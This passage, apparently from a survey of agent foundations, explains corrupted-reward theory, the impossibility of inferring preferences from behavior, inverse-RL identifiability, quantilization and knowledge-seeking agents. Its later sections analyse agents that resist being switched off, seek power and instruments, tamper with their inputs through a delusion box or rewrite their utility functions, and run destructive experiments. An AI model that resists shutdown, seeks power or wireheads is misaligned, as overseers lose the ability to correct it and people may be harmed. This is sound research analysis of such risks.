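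These remedies make later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance, even the precise meanings of "asking" and "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns its objective by an uninfluenceable process but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process, so it does not resist them. If the learning starts to cause trouble, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current objective.

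## What evidence can establish about the true objective

An agent that has no incentive to steer its evidence can still learn the wrong objective, because the evidence may be false or may fit several objectives equally well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed rewards may be false. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a similar problem for agents that learn from human behavior. In both cases, no amount of evidence is enough to identify the true objective without assumptions about how the evidence arises.

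### Rewards that may be false

A *corrupt-reward decision process* is a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent's actions move it from state to state. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* C turns the true reward into the observed reward:

r̂(s) = C(s, r(s))

Suppose a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen. A broken sensor, a software bug and deliberate wireheading are equivalent in the model, since all three create a mismatch between the true reward r and the observed reward r̂.

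The agent sees which state it is in and the observed reward there. It doesn't know r or C, only a class of worlds that it might be in. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by *regret*, the total true reward that the best policy for the actual world would have earned minus the total true reward the agent earned. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret across the worlds in the class.

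### The mirror-image proof

If the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, no policy has a worst-case regret below half the largest worst-case regret of any policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 − r(s) and the corruption function is

C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The observed reward in the mirror world is C⁻(s, 1 − r(s)) = C(s, r(s)), the same as in the original world. If the shower's true reward is 0 and the sensor shows 1, then in the mirror world its true reward is 1 and the sensor still shows 1. A kitchen with a true reward of 0.8 has a true reward of 0.2 in the mirror world, and the sensor shows 0.8 in both.

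Because the agent observes the same things in both worlds, it acts in the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 in every step. If it earns a total of G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can earn in the original world. The policy that earns m there is the best one in the mirror world, where it earns t − m. The agent's regrets are therefore

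original world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, choosing the world where M − m is largest completes the proof.

For example, suppose that over 100 steps the best policy earns 80 and the worst earns 10. An agent that earns 60 has a regret of 20, but its regret in the mirror world is 50. Earning 45 would give it a regret of 35 in both worlds, which is the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve.

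With many states, the worst-case regret is higher than the bound. If the agent can move freely among ten states, it spends at most a tenth of its time in at least one of them. The class includes a world with the same observed rewards in which that state is worth 1 and the others 0, so the agent's long-run average regret in that world is at least 0.9 per step.

More data of the same kind would not help identify the true objective. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar proof about two worlds that produce the same records with the same probabilities but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the records chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two correct actions add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however long the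 records are.

Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because if a class allows every corruption function, nothing connects observed reward to true reward. In practice, designers must therefore state what connection they are assuming.

### Two false readings are enough

Everitt and colleagues then add assumptions that make the problem much easier. They assume that at most q of the risky states are corrupt, and that the designers may have made certain other states, such as the laboratory, completely safe. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common enough that, for example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2.

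They compare a reward maximizer with an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. One might expect the second agent to do much better. But both can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states, even if only two states are corrupt. The proof for n = 10 needs two worlds:

| State | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
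|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | As observed | As observed |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Once the agent has visited every state, its prior and observations give it a favorite state, presumably state 10. In world B it therefore stays in state 10 and earns 0.1 per step instead of the 1 it could earn in state 1, so its regret is 0.9. If its favorite were state 4, another world with the same observations would have a reward of 0.1 in state 4 and 1 in state 1. If its favorite were state 1, its regret would be 0.9 in world A. The argument requires only that the agent has a single favorite, which is true of nearly all priors.

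This result concerns the worst case. An agent that considers world B very unlikely is right, by its own beliefs, to choose state 10, and it will usually do well if its prior is good. But its evidence can never correct a bad prior, because every visit to state 10 produces the same reading and the safe states provide no information about the risky ones.

### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so no reading from another state can contradict a corrupt state's reading. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* if the agent can also learn a state's reward while in a different state. At each step, the agent receives a reading for a randomly chosen state, or a blank if that state's reward is not observable from the agent's current state.

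Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it gets a reading only for the room it is in. If it reads 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, the true values could be (0, 1), (0, 0) if room 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if room 1 is. It can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both rooms to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent can get readings for both rooms from either one. If it reads (0, 1) in each room, the true values must be (0, 1), because any other values would require both rooms to be corrupt.

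When the readings disagree, the agent can take a majority vote. If at most q states are corrupt and it has readings of some state from more than 2q states, more than half of those readings must be correct. For example, if at most one state is corrupt, and the shower's value appears to be 1 from the shower but 0 from the kitchen and the garden, the true value must be 0. With readings from only the shower and the kitchen, the agent could not tell which was false.

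An agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can reach every state from every other and if every state is observable either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. The average regret of the agent that maximizes expected true reward then falls to zero in the long run. The proof relies on random wandering and gives only a very loose upper bound on how long this takes. For a grid of 25 squares, with five actions and at most eight steps between any two squares, the bound is about 8 × 10^16 steps.

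Everitt and colleagues apply this condition to several ways of teaching an agent values. Stories can describe any state and reach the agent in many places, so a majority vote is realistic. Careful human evaluations can take place in a safe laboratory. Inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because a person's action is informative mainly about states the person could soon reach.

In one example, a person and an agent move between two rooms. In room 2, the agent always sees the person try to stay, yet they end up in each room half the time. The person may prefer room 2 and often fail to stay there, or may prefer room 1 and often fail to get there, while a fault in room 2 makes the agent misread their actions. Both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that thinks faults are rare will stay in room 2 forever, which is the worst possible policy if the person prefers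 room 1. The agent cannot check from room 1, because the person's actions there give no evidence about which room they prefer.

The voting argument assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what it is learning about. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor but much less so for human error, because voting can't correct a prejudice that all the stories share.

### Choosing at random among good states

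When designers cannot provide decoupled feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilization*, a method due to Jessica Taylor. The agent visits every state and then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. In world B, an agent with a threshold of 0.55 would choose among states 6 to 10. Their true rewards average 0.62, so its expected regret would be 0.38 instead of 0.9.

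If q of N states are corrupt, the best threshold under the same easy conditions is 1 − √(q/N), and the average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

This is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt. Randomness helps because the proof of the earlier theorem puts the false readings in exactly the states the agent would choose, and a random choice will probably miss them. The method depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

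The experiments used a small grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9, and empty squares were worth 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps.

| Agent | Average true reward, one goal square | Average true reward, four goal squares |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with more random choices (softmax) | 0.03 | 0.11 |
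| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.92 in both cases because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. With four goal squares, an agent that picks one of the five high-reward squares at random should average 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is close to what the quantilizing agents earned. Their results varied widely because one unlucky choice could spoil a run. With one goal square, quantilizing was much less reliable.

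All these results assume that the agent knows which state it is in and cannot change the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues leave open the case of an agent that builds a delusion box around itself.

### Behavior and the planner behind it

Armstrong and Mindermann consider evidence from human behavior. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside the difficulty of gathering data, they assume the learner already knows π perfectly, so it could predict the person's action in any situation.

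Every reward function R is compatible with any policy π, because some planner turns R into π. For example, the chess learner that watched someone capture a queen became 94% sure that the person was playing ordinary chess, but only because it assumed a reliability of β = 2. Someone who wanted to lose and had β = −2, and so tended to choose the worse move, would also capture the queen 88% of the time. If the learner considers both values of β equally likely, a capture has a probability of one half under either set of rules, so its confidence in ordinary chess stays at 2/3.

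In terms of Bayes's rule, the likelihood of the behavior under R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because a reversed goal with a reversed planner predicts the same action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also carry over the result about corrupted rewards, so an agent that acts on its guess about R may have at least half the worst possible regret. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

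### Why simplicity does not settle it

A preference for simple hypotheses usually overcomes results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here, because some absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward function is | 0 everywhere | Has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Is perfectly rational |
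| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Is perfectly anti-rational |

Let (p, R) be the pair that fits with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can apply p to R to get π, then build any of the three absurd pairs from π. Each absurd pair is therefore only a few bits more complex than (p, R). The forum post *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* accepts this result as mathematically valid but says it seems at first to have little practical interest, since people usually find it obvious what others want.

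Reversing both the planner and the goal in a reasonable pair (p, R) gives a negative pair that is about equally simple. If the reversal adds two bits, the negative pair has a quarter of the original's prior weight, and no observed behavior can change that ratio. A learner that gave 80% to R and 20% to −R would still pursue R. But the programming language might make the reversed pair shorter, which could lead the learner to pursue −R.

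If the reasonable pair were the shortest, Solomonoff's prior would favor it over the three absurd pairs in the table, even though they are nearly as short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably longer, partly because it has to specify every human bias precisely. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule that derives goals from behavior.

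These reasons do not prove the conjecture. Human behavior is very complex, so a reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce it. If behavior really does come from goals and planning, an absurd pair would have to contain the reasonable one in some form. People have searched for simple laws of physics for a long time, and few have concluded that simplicity is useless there. The best answer to this objection is that a reasonable pair has to specify which actions are mistakes, in addition to the behavior. The brain also may not divide neatly into goals and planning, and someone would then have to decide which parts to count as goals.

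Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the absurd pairs still rank among the best when long running times also count against a pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but probably not others that divide the behavior between the two parts.

### Adding assumptions about people

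People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These beliefs do not come from observation alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. It compares such assumptions to labeled examples in machine learning, and considers it prohibitively complex to write them all out by hand.

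A comment on the forum post *Reward learning summary* proposes a prior over planners based on the average reward each would earn if given a random reward function, with simple functions more likely. Planners with higher averages are more probable, as if evolution had selected them. This would count against the planner that ignores its reward function and the one that minimizes reward. The proposal is sensible, but it still assumes that people tend to be good at getting what they want.

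Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions might also help identify its objective. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and call because he probably doesn't have the winning hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because his manner makes her think he does have it. Both motives lead to the same call through different calculations. If Alice were a program whose variables one could interpret, one could check whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behavior. With a human brain, the hard part is interpreting the variables.

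### What behavior reveals once the planner is fixed

Most researchers who study how to infer goals assume a theory of how people choose and examine what remains unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that economists and machine-learning researchers both do this. Both assume that people maximize expected reward, and in both fields several reward functions can explain the same behavior.

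*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an exact result for the common theory in which people choose better actions with higher probability. Two reward functions produce the same behavior if and only if they differ by a *potential*, a number Φ(s) for each state. The second function is then

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(s)

Here β is the discount factor, not the reliability from the chess example. Suppose β = 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has 0. Entering the kitchen adds 9 to the reward. Each later step in the kitchen subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. Discounted back to the moment of entering, the deductions total 9 whether the agent stays forever or leaves after one step, so the extra reward always cancels out.

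The cancellation depends on where the door leads. If builders rearrange the house so that the door opens onto the cellar, the learned reward function still gives an extra 9 for using it, but no later penalty cancels the bonus. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for the standard theories of choice, this kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, but good behavior is not guaranteed in a new one. Rawat and Rust describe a successful application that stays close to its original setting. It inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

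Watching people in different environments can remove the ambiguity about their reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are enough to determine it up to a constant, if people have the same goals in both and choose in the way the theory assumes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which this works.

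A wrong theory of how an agent plans can still single out one reward function, and that function can be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested a toy problem with two experts who looked different distances ahead. For every pair of discount factors the researchers assumed, exactly one reward function (up to a constant) reproduced the experts' behavior. About 40% of these functions did badly on new tasks. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a small error in the assumed discount factor or in the model of how the environment works can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This matters because the standard theories assume that people discount the future by a constant factor, and people seem not to.

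Human feedback can also leave the reward function partly ambiguous when people see only part of what an agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that this ambiguity can remain even if the learner knows exactly how likely the person is to prefer any one observation over another.

Economists have also studied people who are not fully rational. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) shows that choices usually reveal how common each type of decision-maker is in a population, once the researcher has specified the types. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who pay limited attention because attention is costly. Their choices reveal the cost of attention and some of their payoffs, even if their beliefs are wrong and the researcher does not know them. The choices reveal only certain features of the remaining payoffs unless the researcher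 knows those beliefs. These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's because the researcher's theory of attention already specifies the form of the planner.

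## Knowledge-seeking agents

A *knowledge-seeking agent* aims only to learn which environment it is in, so it needs no teacher to set tasks or hand out rewards. The robot with the faulty reward sensor and the learner that watches people, by contrast, depend on assumptions about their evidence because they are trying to discover someone else's objective. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the knowledge-seeking agent as a model halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction. It chooses actions as AIXI does, but only to work out what produces its observations.

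### Utility from ruling out environments

Let ρ(h) be the total prior weight of the programs that are still consistent with the history h. Ring and Orseau define the agent's utility as

u(h) = −ρ(h)

The agent values only the utility it will have a fixed number of cycles from now, so it tries to rule out as much as possible by then. If the prior weights add up to 1, its utility starts at −1 and rises as it eliminates programs. Its utility can never rise above −ρ(q), where q is the true program, because no observation rules out q.

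Suppose the agent can do one of two experiments. In the first, half of the surviving weight belongs to programs that would output 0 and half to programs that would output 1, so half the weight survives whatever happens. In the second, the split is 90% to 10%. The agent is then left with 0.9 of the weight with probability 0.9 and 0.1 of it with probability 0.1, an average of 0.82. It chooses the first experiment, because it is less able to predict the result. In general, the weight it expects to be left with after action a is

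Σ ρ(o | ha) · ρ(hao) = ρ(h) · Σ ρ(o | ha)²

Because of the squares, later writers call this the *square* version. Two other versions measure knowledge differently. Here they are as utilities for a single cycle, in which the agent takes action a and observes o:

- **Square:** u = −ρ(o | ha). Its expected value is −Σ ρ(o | ha)².
- **Shannon:** u = −log₂ ρ(o | ha). Its expected value is −Σ ρ(o | ha) · log₂ ρ(o | ha), which is the *entropy* of the next observation, measured in bits.
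- **Information gain:** u = H(h) − H(hao). Here H(h) = −Σ w(q | h) · log₂ w(q | h), and w(q | h) is the probability that the agent gives environment q after history h.

The first two agents are *entropy-seeking*, since they look for observations they cannot predict. The third is *information-seeking*, since it looks for observations that make it more certain about its environment. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, designed it for environments that involve chance. A single observation can make this agent less certain, but observations never do so on average.

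### Two levers

The versions behave differently when something in the world is random. Suppose an agent has two levers. The coin lever outputs the result of a fair coin flip, and the agent knows the odds. The fixed lever always outputs the same bit, which the agent initially thinks is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| | Coin lever, every pull | Fixed lever, first pull | Fixed lever, later pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
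| Entropy of the observation | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The entropy-seeker can pull the coin lever forever and get 1 bit of surprise each time. Pulling the fixed lever once is also worth 1 bit, so the agent has no reason to prefer either lever for that pull. If the coin lever rolled a six-sided die instead, each roll would be worth 2.58 bits, and the agent would never pull the fixed lever.

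The information-seeker pulls the fixed lever first, which takes its beliefs from 50–50 to certainty, a gain of 1 bit. It would gain no information from the coin, because both of its hypotheses about the fixed lever predict the coin equally well. After one pull it has nothing left to learn and is indifferent between the levers.

Most real experiments mix the two cases. Suppose a third lever outputs 1 either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The entropy of the first observation is again 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of this would remain even if the agent knew the odds. The information gain is the other 0.53 bits. The general rule is

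expected information gain = entropy of the observation − Σ w(q | h) · (entropy of the observation if q is true)

When no environment involves chance, the last term is zero and the Shannon and information-gain versions agree.

AIXI loses nothing by treating a noisy world as a mixture of deterministic programs, but for a knowledge-seeking agent, what the designer counts as an environment determines whether coin flips are knowledge. An agent that treats every possible sequence of flips as a separate hypothesis rules out half of the remaining hypotheses with each flip, which counts as learning by its own measure. The information-seeker treats the fair coin as one hypothesis, so once it knows the coin is fair, it learns nothing from more flips.

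### The delusion box

Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau gave a delusion box, the knowledge-seeker is the only one they expect not to use it constantly. Their argument reverses the one for the prediction-seeker. The knowledge-seeker tries to minimize the total weight of the worlds consistent with its observations. If it programs the box to send it some sequence of observations, every world that contains a box would produce that sequence, so the total cannot fall below the combined weight of those worlds. If their combined weight is 2^(−20) and the true world has a weight of 2^(−1000), an agent that always uses the box has at least 2^(−20) left. An agent that watches the inner environment does better, because it can get much closer to 2^(−1000).

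The claim is only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box. A knowledge-seeking chess player might well fix its sensor at 1 for a game to find out what happens, then go back to observing the board.

Ring and Orseau make this argument for a variant of the agent that already knows the true environment. The variant predicts the results of its actions perfectly, but its utility still depends on the prior of an agent that knows nothing. It can therefore choose the actions that would teach such an agent the most, while an agent that is still learning has to guess which actions those are. Ring and Orseau expect the learner to behave like this variant eventually, but they don't prove it, and they give no threshold like the one for the reward maximizer.

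The gap does not look hard to narrow. Suppose a learner is 99% sure that it has a box and considers programming it to output 0. If there is no box, it expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The entropy of its next observation is then only 0.045 bits, because it already knows what the box will do, while watching an unpredictable inner environment could give it a full bit. More generally, the box computes its output from the true observation, and no function of an observation contains more information about the inner environment than the observation itself.

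In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau gave a broader reason why this agent would not wirehead. Rewards are easy to fake, he said, but an agent cannot fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial objective with this property.

The claim fails for the entropy-seeker if the box can draw on a source of randomness, since the agent could then program it to emit noise and be surprised forever. Orseau conceded that his 2011 agent might watch a detuned television indefinitely, and that one could call this self-delusion. The claim also assumes unlimited computing power. A real computer can't always predict the output of a program it wrote, so a knowledge-seeking one might be surprised endlessly by its own random-number generator. Finally, the claim covers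 only input tampering. A hedonistic knowledge-seeker, which scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, would still replace its function with one that always returns the maximum.

Orseau also warned against confusing knowledge-seeking with learning to predict every possible future. An agent with the second goal could enter a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, because its predictions would then be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to entering the trap, because its observations there would not rule out any environment.

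### What the agent is sure to learn

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value any policy could achieve from the same point. For knowledge-seeking agents, value means knowledge, not reward. Orseau proved this property for his original agent and a class of horizons. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that the Shannon and information-gain versions both have it in all deterministic computable environments. An agent would lack this property if it settled on its delusion box while it could still learn much from the inner environment within its horizon. The theorem therefore supports Ring and Orseau's expectation about the knowledge-seeking agent, at least in deterministic environments.

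AIXI is not asymptotically optimal for reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores only when it expects the result to be useful, and stops once it is sure enough about the environment. The knowledge-seeker never has to weigh exploring against using what it knows, because exploring is its goal. The information-seeker also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, whereas AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the value of what it does.

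The information-seeking agent may never become certain which environment it is in. For example, Aslanides considers the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Nothing the agent observes before then can rule this out, and there are similar hypotheses for every later date.

Leike and Hutter also asked whether a computer could approximate these agents. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell at any given moment whether it has settled. They consider this the minimum requirement for an ideal model. For finite horizons, they prove that both kinds of knowledge-seeker have limit-computable policies that come within any chosen margin of optimal. For exactly optimal policies, they prove only that a program could find them by successive guesses if it had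 a device that reveals whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary computer can provide.

An entropy-seeking agent can prefer an uninformative action if the probabilities it assigns to all possible next observations add up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs stop producing observations. Leike and Hutter describe two equally likely environments and two actions. Action α produces an observation only 10% of the time, but that observation is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β produces a 0 half the time in both. Without rescaling, α scores −2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.43 and β scores −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent prefers β, which teaches it nothing about which environment it is in. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives α a score of 1 bit and β a score of 0.

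Knowledge-seeking can also help a reward maximizer. Tor Lattimore's *BayesExp* agent normally acts like AIXI, but in each cycle it calculates how much an information-seeker could learn. If this exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, BayesExp explores for a while, then returns to maximizing reward. Its average shortfall from the best possible reward tends to zero in every computable environment, including noisy ones, provided its horizon does not grow too fast. Discounting by a constant factor per cycle meets this condition. Leike and Hutter built a limit-computable version.

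### Three explorers in a maze

Aslanides compared the square, Shannon and information-seeking agents in a 10-by-10 grid maze like the one in the wireheading demonstration. The dispenser gave a reward with probability 0.75 in each cycle, and each agent had 50 runs of 200 cycles each. An agent's score was the percentage of reachable tiles it visited.

Aslanides gave the agents two kinds of model. With the first, an agent was uncertain about each tile separately. With the second, it knew the layout of the maze and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was. The table shows the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

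| Agent | Uncertain about every tile | Uncertain only about the dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 98.8 (0.9) | 77.2 (20.6) |
| Square | 86.9 (7.8) | 66.2 (27.4) |
| Shannon | 72.7 (10.0) | 65.9 (29.6) |

The second model gives the agents little to learn. Once an information-seeker has found the dispenser, it knows everything about its world, so every action has zero value to it and it moves at random. The entropy-seekers stay on the dispenser because its irregular payouts are the only thing left that they can't predict. The standard deviations are large because the time to find the dispenser depended on luck. Agents found it almost immediately in some runs and only after a long search in others.

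With the first model, finding the dispenser reveals nothing about the other tiles, so the information-seeker has a reason to keep exploring. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) describes a run in which the agent found the dispenser early, ignored it and explored the rest of the maze.

The Shannon agent did worse than the square agent partly because of how it planned. The planning program needs to know the range of possible utilities. The square utility always lies between −1 and 0, but the Shannon utility has no upper limit because it keeps rising as observations become less probable. An observation with a probability of one in a million has a utility of about 20 bits. Aslanides had to pick a limit arbitrarily, and a bad choice distorts the agent's plans.

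Aslanides also placed a tile that emitted random observations next to the starting point. Both entropy-seekers stopped there and watched it for the rest of the run, while the information-seeker explored normally. This matches the theory of the two levers. However, the information-seeker's worst-case planning time grows with the square of the number of environments it considers, while AIXI's grows linearly.

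With the second model, the entropy-seekers collected more reward than the reward maximizer, and this result remains unexplained. The dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, so the entropy-seekers had a reason to stay there, but a reward maximizer with the same beliefs should have done at least as well. Aslanides thought a fault in the planning program was implausible but had no better explanation. This makes the exact scores less trustworthy, though not the behavior at the noisy tile, which follows directly from the definitions.

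### Curiosity in limited agents

More recent work tries to give curiosity to agents that cannot consider every possible environment. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares agents that explore by seeking novelty, information gain or *empowerment*, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. Information gain produced more thorough exploration than novelty, both in a small world that the agent could represent as a table and with Dreamer, a system that learns a neural-network model of its surroundings. The network cannot calculate the ideal information gain, so the experiment instead measured how far each observation moved the model's estimate of the hidden state. Random events might also raise this number, because they change the agent's estimate of the current state without teaching it anything about how the world works.

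Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, consider an agent that is part of its environment and so always has less capacity than the environment does. They propose that it should seek *interactivity*, meaning that its future behavior should be as complex as possible while remaining predictable from its past experience. Neither lever would provide lasting interactivity, because the coin's output is complex but unpredictable and the fixed lever's output is predictable but trivial. In practice, they measure interactivity by how much an agent reduces its prediction error by continuing to learn, compared with one that has stopped. In their tests, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear ones sustained more of it as they grew.

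*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) bases a research agenda on the same idea, under the name of learning progress. It describes an agent that must divide a limited budget among observing, acting and deliberating, and proposes staged experiments to test the approach. Measuring curiosity as progress would protect such an agent from the coin lever, because its guesses about the coin are wrong half the time at first and never improve. *QKSA*, by Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels, extends the information-seeker to quantum environments by replacing information gain with measures of the distance between quantum states.

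### Experiments that cannot be undone

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent, which behaves as its designers intended, may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They reasoned that it is interested in every part of its environment, especially the complex parts, while the other agents are interested only in some inner value.

However, an agent can be interested in something without wanting to preserve it. Suppose an agent studies an ant colony. It can watch the ants and learn 5 bits a day, or it can flood the nest and learn 600 bits in a week from how the colony collapses, after which there is nothing more to learn. Over 200 days, watching alone yields 1,000 bits, while watching for 193 days and then flooding the nest yields 965 + 600 = 1,565 bits. The agent therefore protects the colony only until the last week. An agent whose horizon moves forward with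 it could put off the flood every day, as long as watching still taught it something. Neither agent takes the ants' welfare into account, and the same would be true if they were studying people.

Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which would end its learning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that pressing a button will shut the agent in a room where nothing ever changes. By pressing it, the agent would learn whether this is so, which is worth 0.47 bits, but it would have a 10% chance of losing everything else it could still learn. It therefore presses only if it expects to learn less than 4.7 bits afterwards if it stays free. This caution protects only the agent's own learning, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a button that would destroy a distant city without harming its laboratory.

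Thorough exploration can also endanger the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies reward-maximizing agents that are sure to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including noisy ones. It proves that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if its environment keeps presenting chances for this to happen. To be sure it isn't missing a better policy, the agent has to keep trying things it has reason to fear. A commenter on a forum post about the proof, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, concluded that even weaker forms of optimality demand too much, because the agent must try everything once.

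The theorem does not directly cover an agent that maximizes information, since destruction would prevent that agent from learning more. But it does make the optimality results less attractive, because a guarantee of optimality in the limit does not ensure that the agent will get there intact. Aslanides points out that once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy counts as optimal, because none can do better from there.

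A knowledge-seeking agent would also have reason to defend itself. Ring and Orseau argue that, unlike the reward maximizer with a delusion box, it does not reduce to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simplified agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. This agent must stay intact to be surprised, but it must also find something surprising, so survival is only a means to its goal. Survival is still necessary, and Ring and Orseau accept that the agent must prevent the environment from modifying it. An agent that expects to learn 5 bits a day for the next 1,000 days would lose 5,000 bits by being switched off today, so it would resist.

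*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that curiosity can lead an agent to acquire power even when power brings no immediate reward, because more control over its surroundings lets it reach and learn from more states. The argument is theoretical and has no experiments, but it fits the definition of a knowledge-seeker, which values a larger telescope or laboratory by how much it could learn with it. Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer can stop competing for resources once its reward is secure, but a knowledge-seeker can use more instruments until nothing within its horizon is left to discover.

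## Whether redefining the objective makes it less arbitrary

Orseau described the knowledge-seeking agent's goal as "not to maximize arbitrary rewards". The other alternatives to the reward maximizer are appealing for a similar reason, since each replaces a signal that someone could set to any value with something that seems closer to what matters. Whether this makes an objective less arbitrary depends on what "arbitrary" means.

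### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

An objective can be arbitrary in three senses. First, rationality may not require it. The rules of rational choice in formal agent theory are the two expectimax equations, which accept any utility function, so an agent with a different objective need not be making a mistake. Second, a designer may have chosen it when they could have chosen another. Third, it may be that no possible observation would show it to be right and the alternatives wrong.

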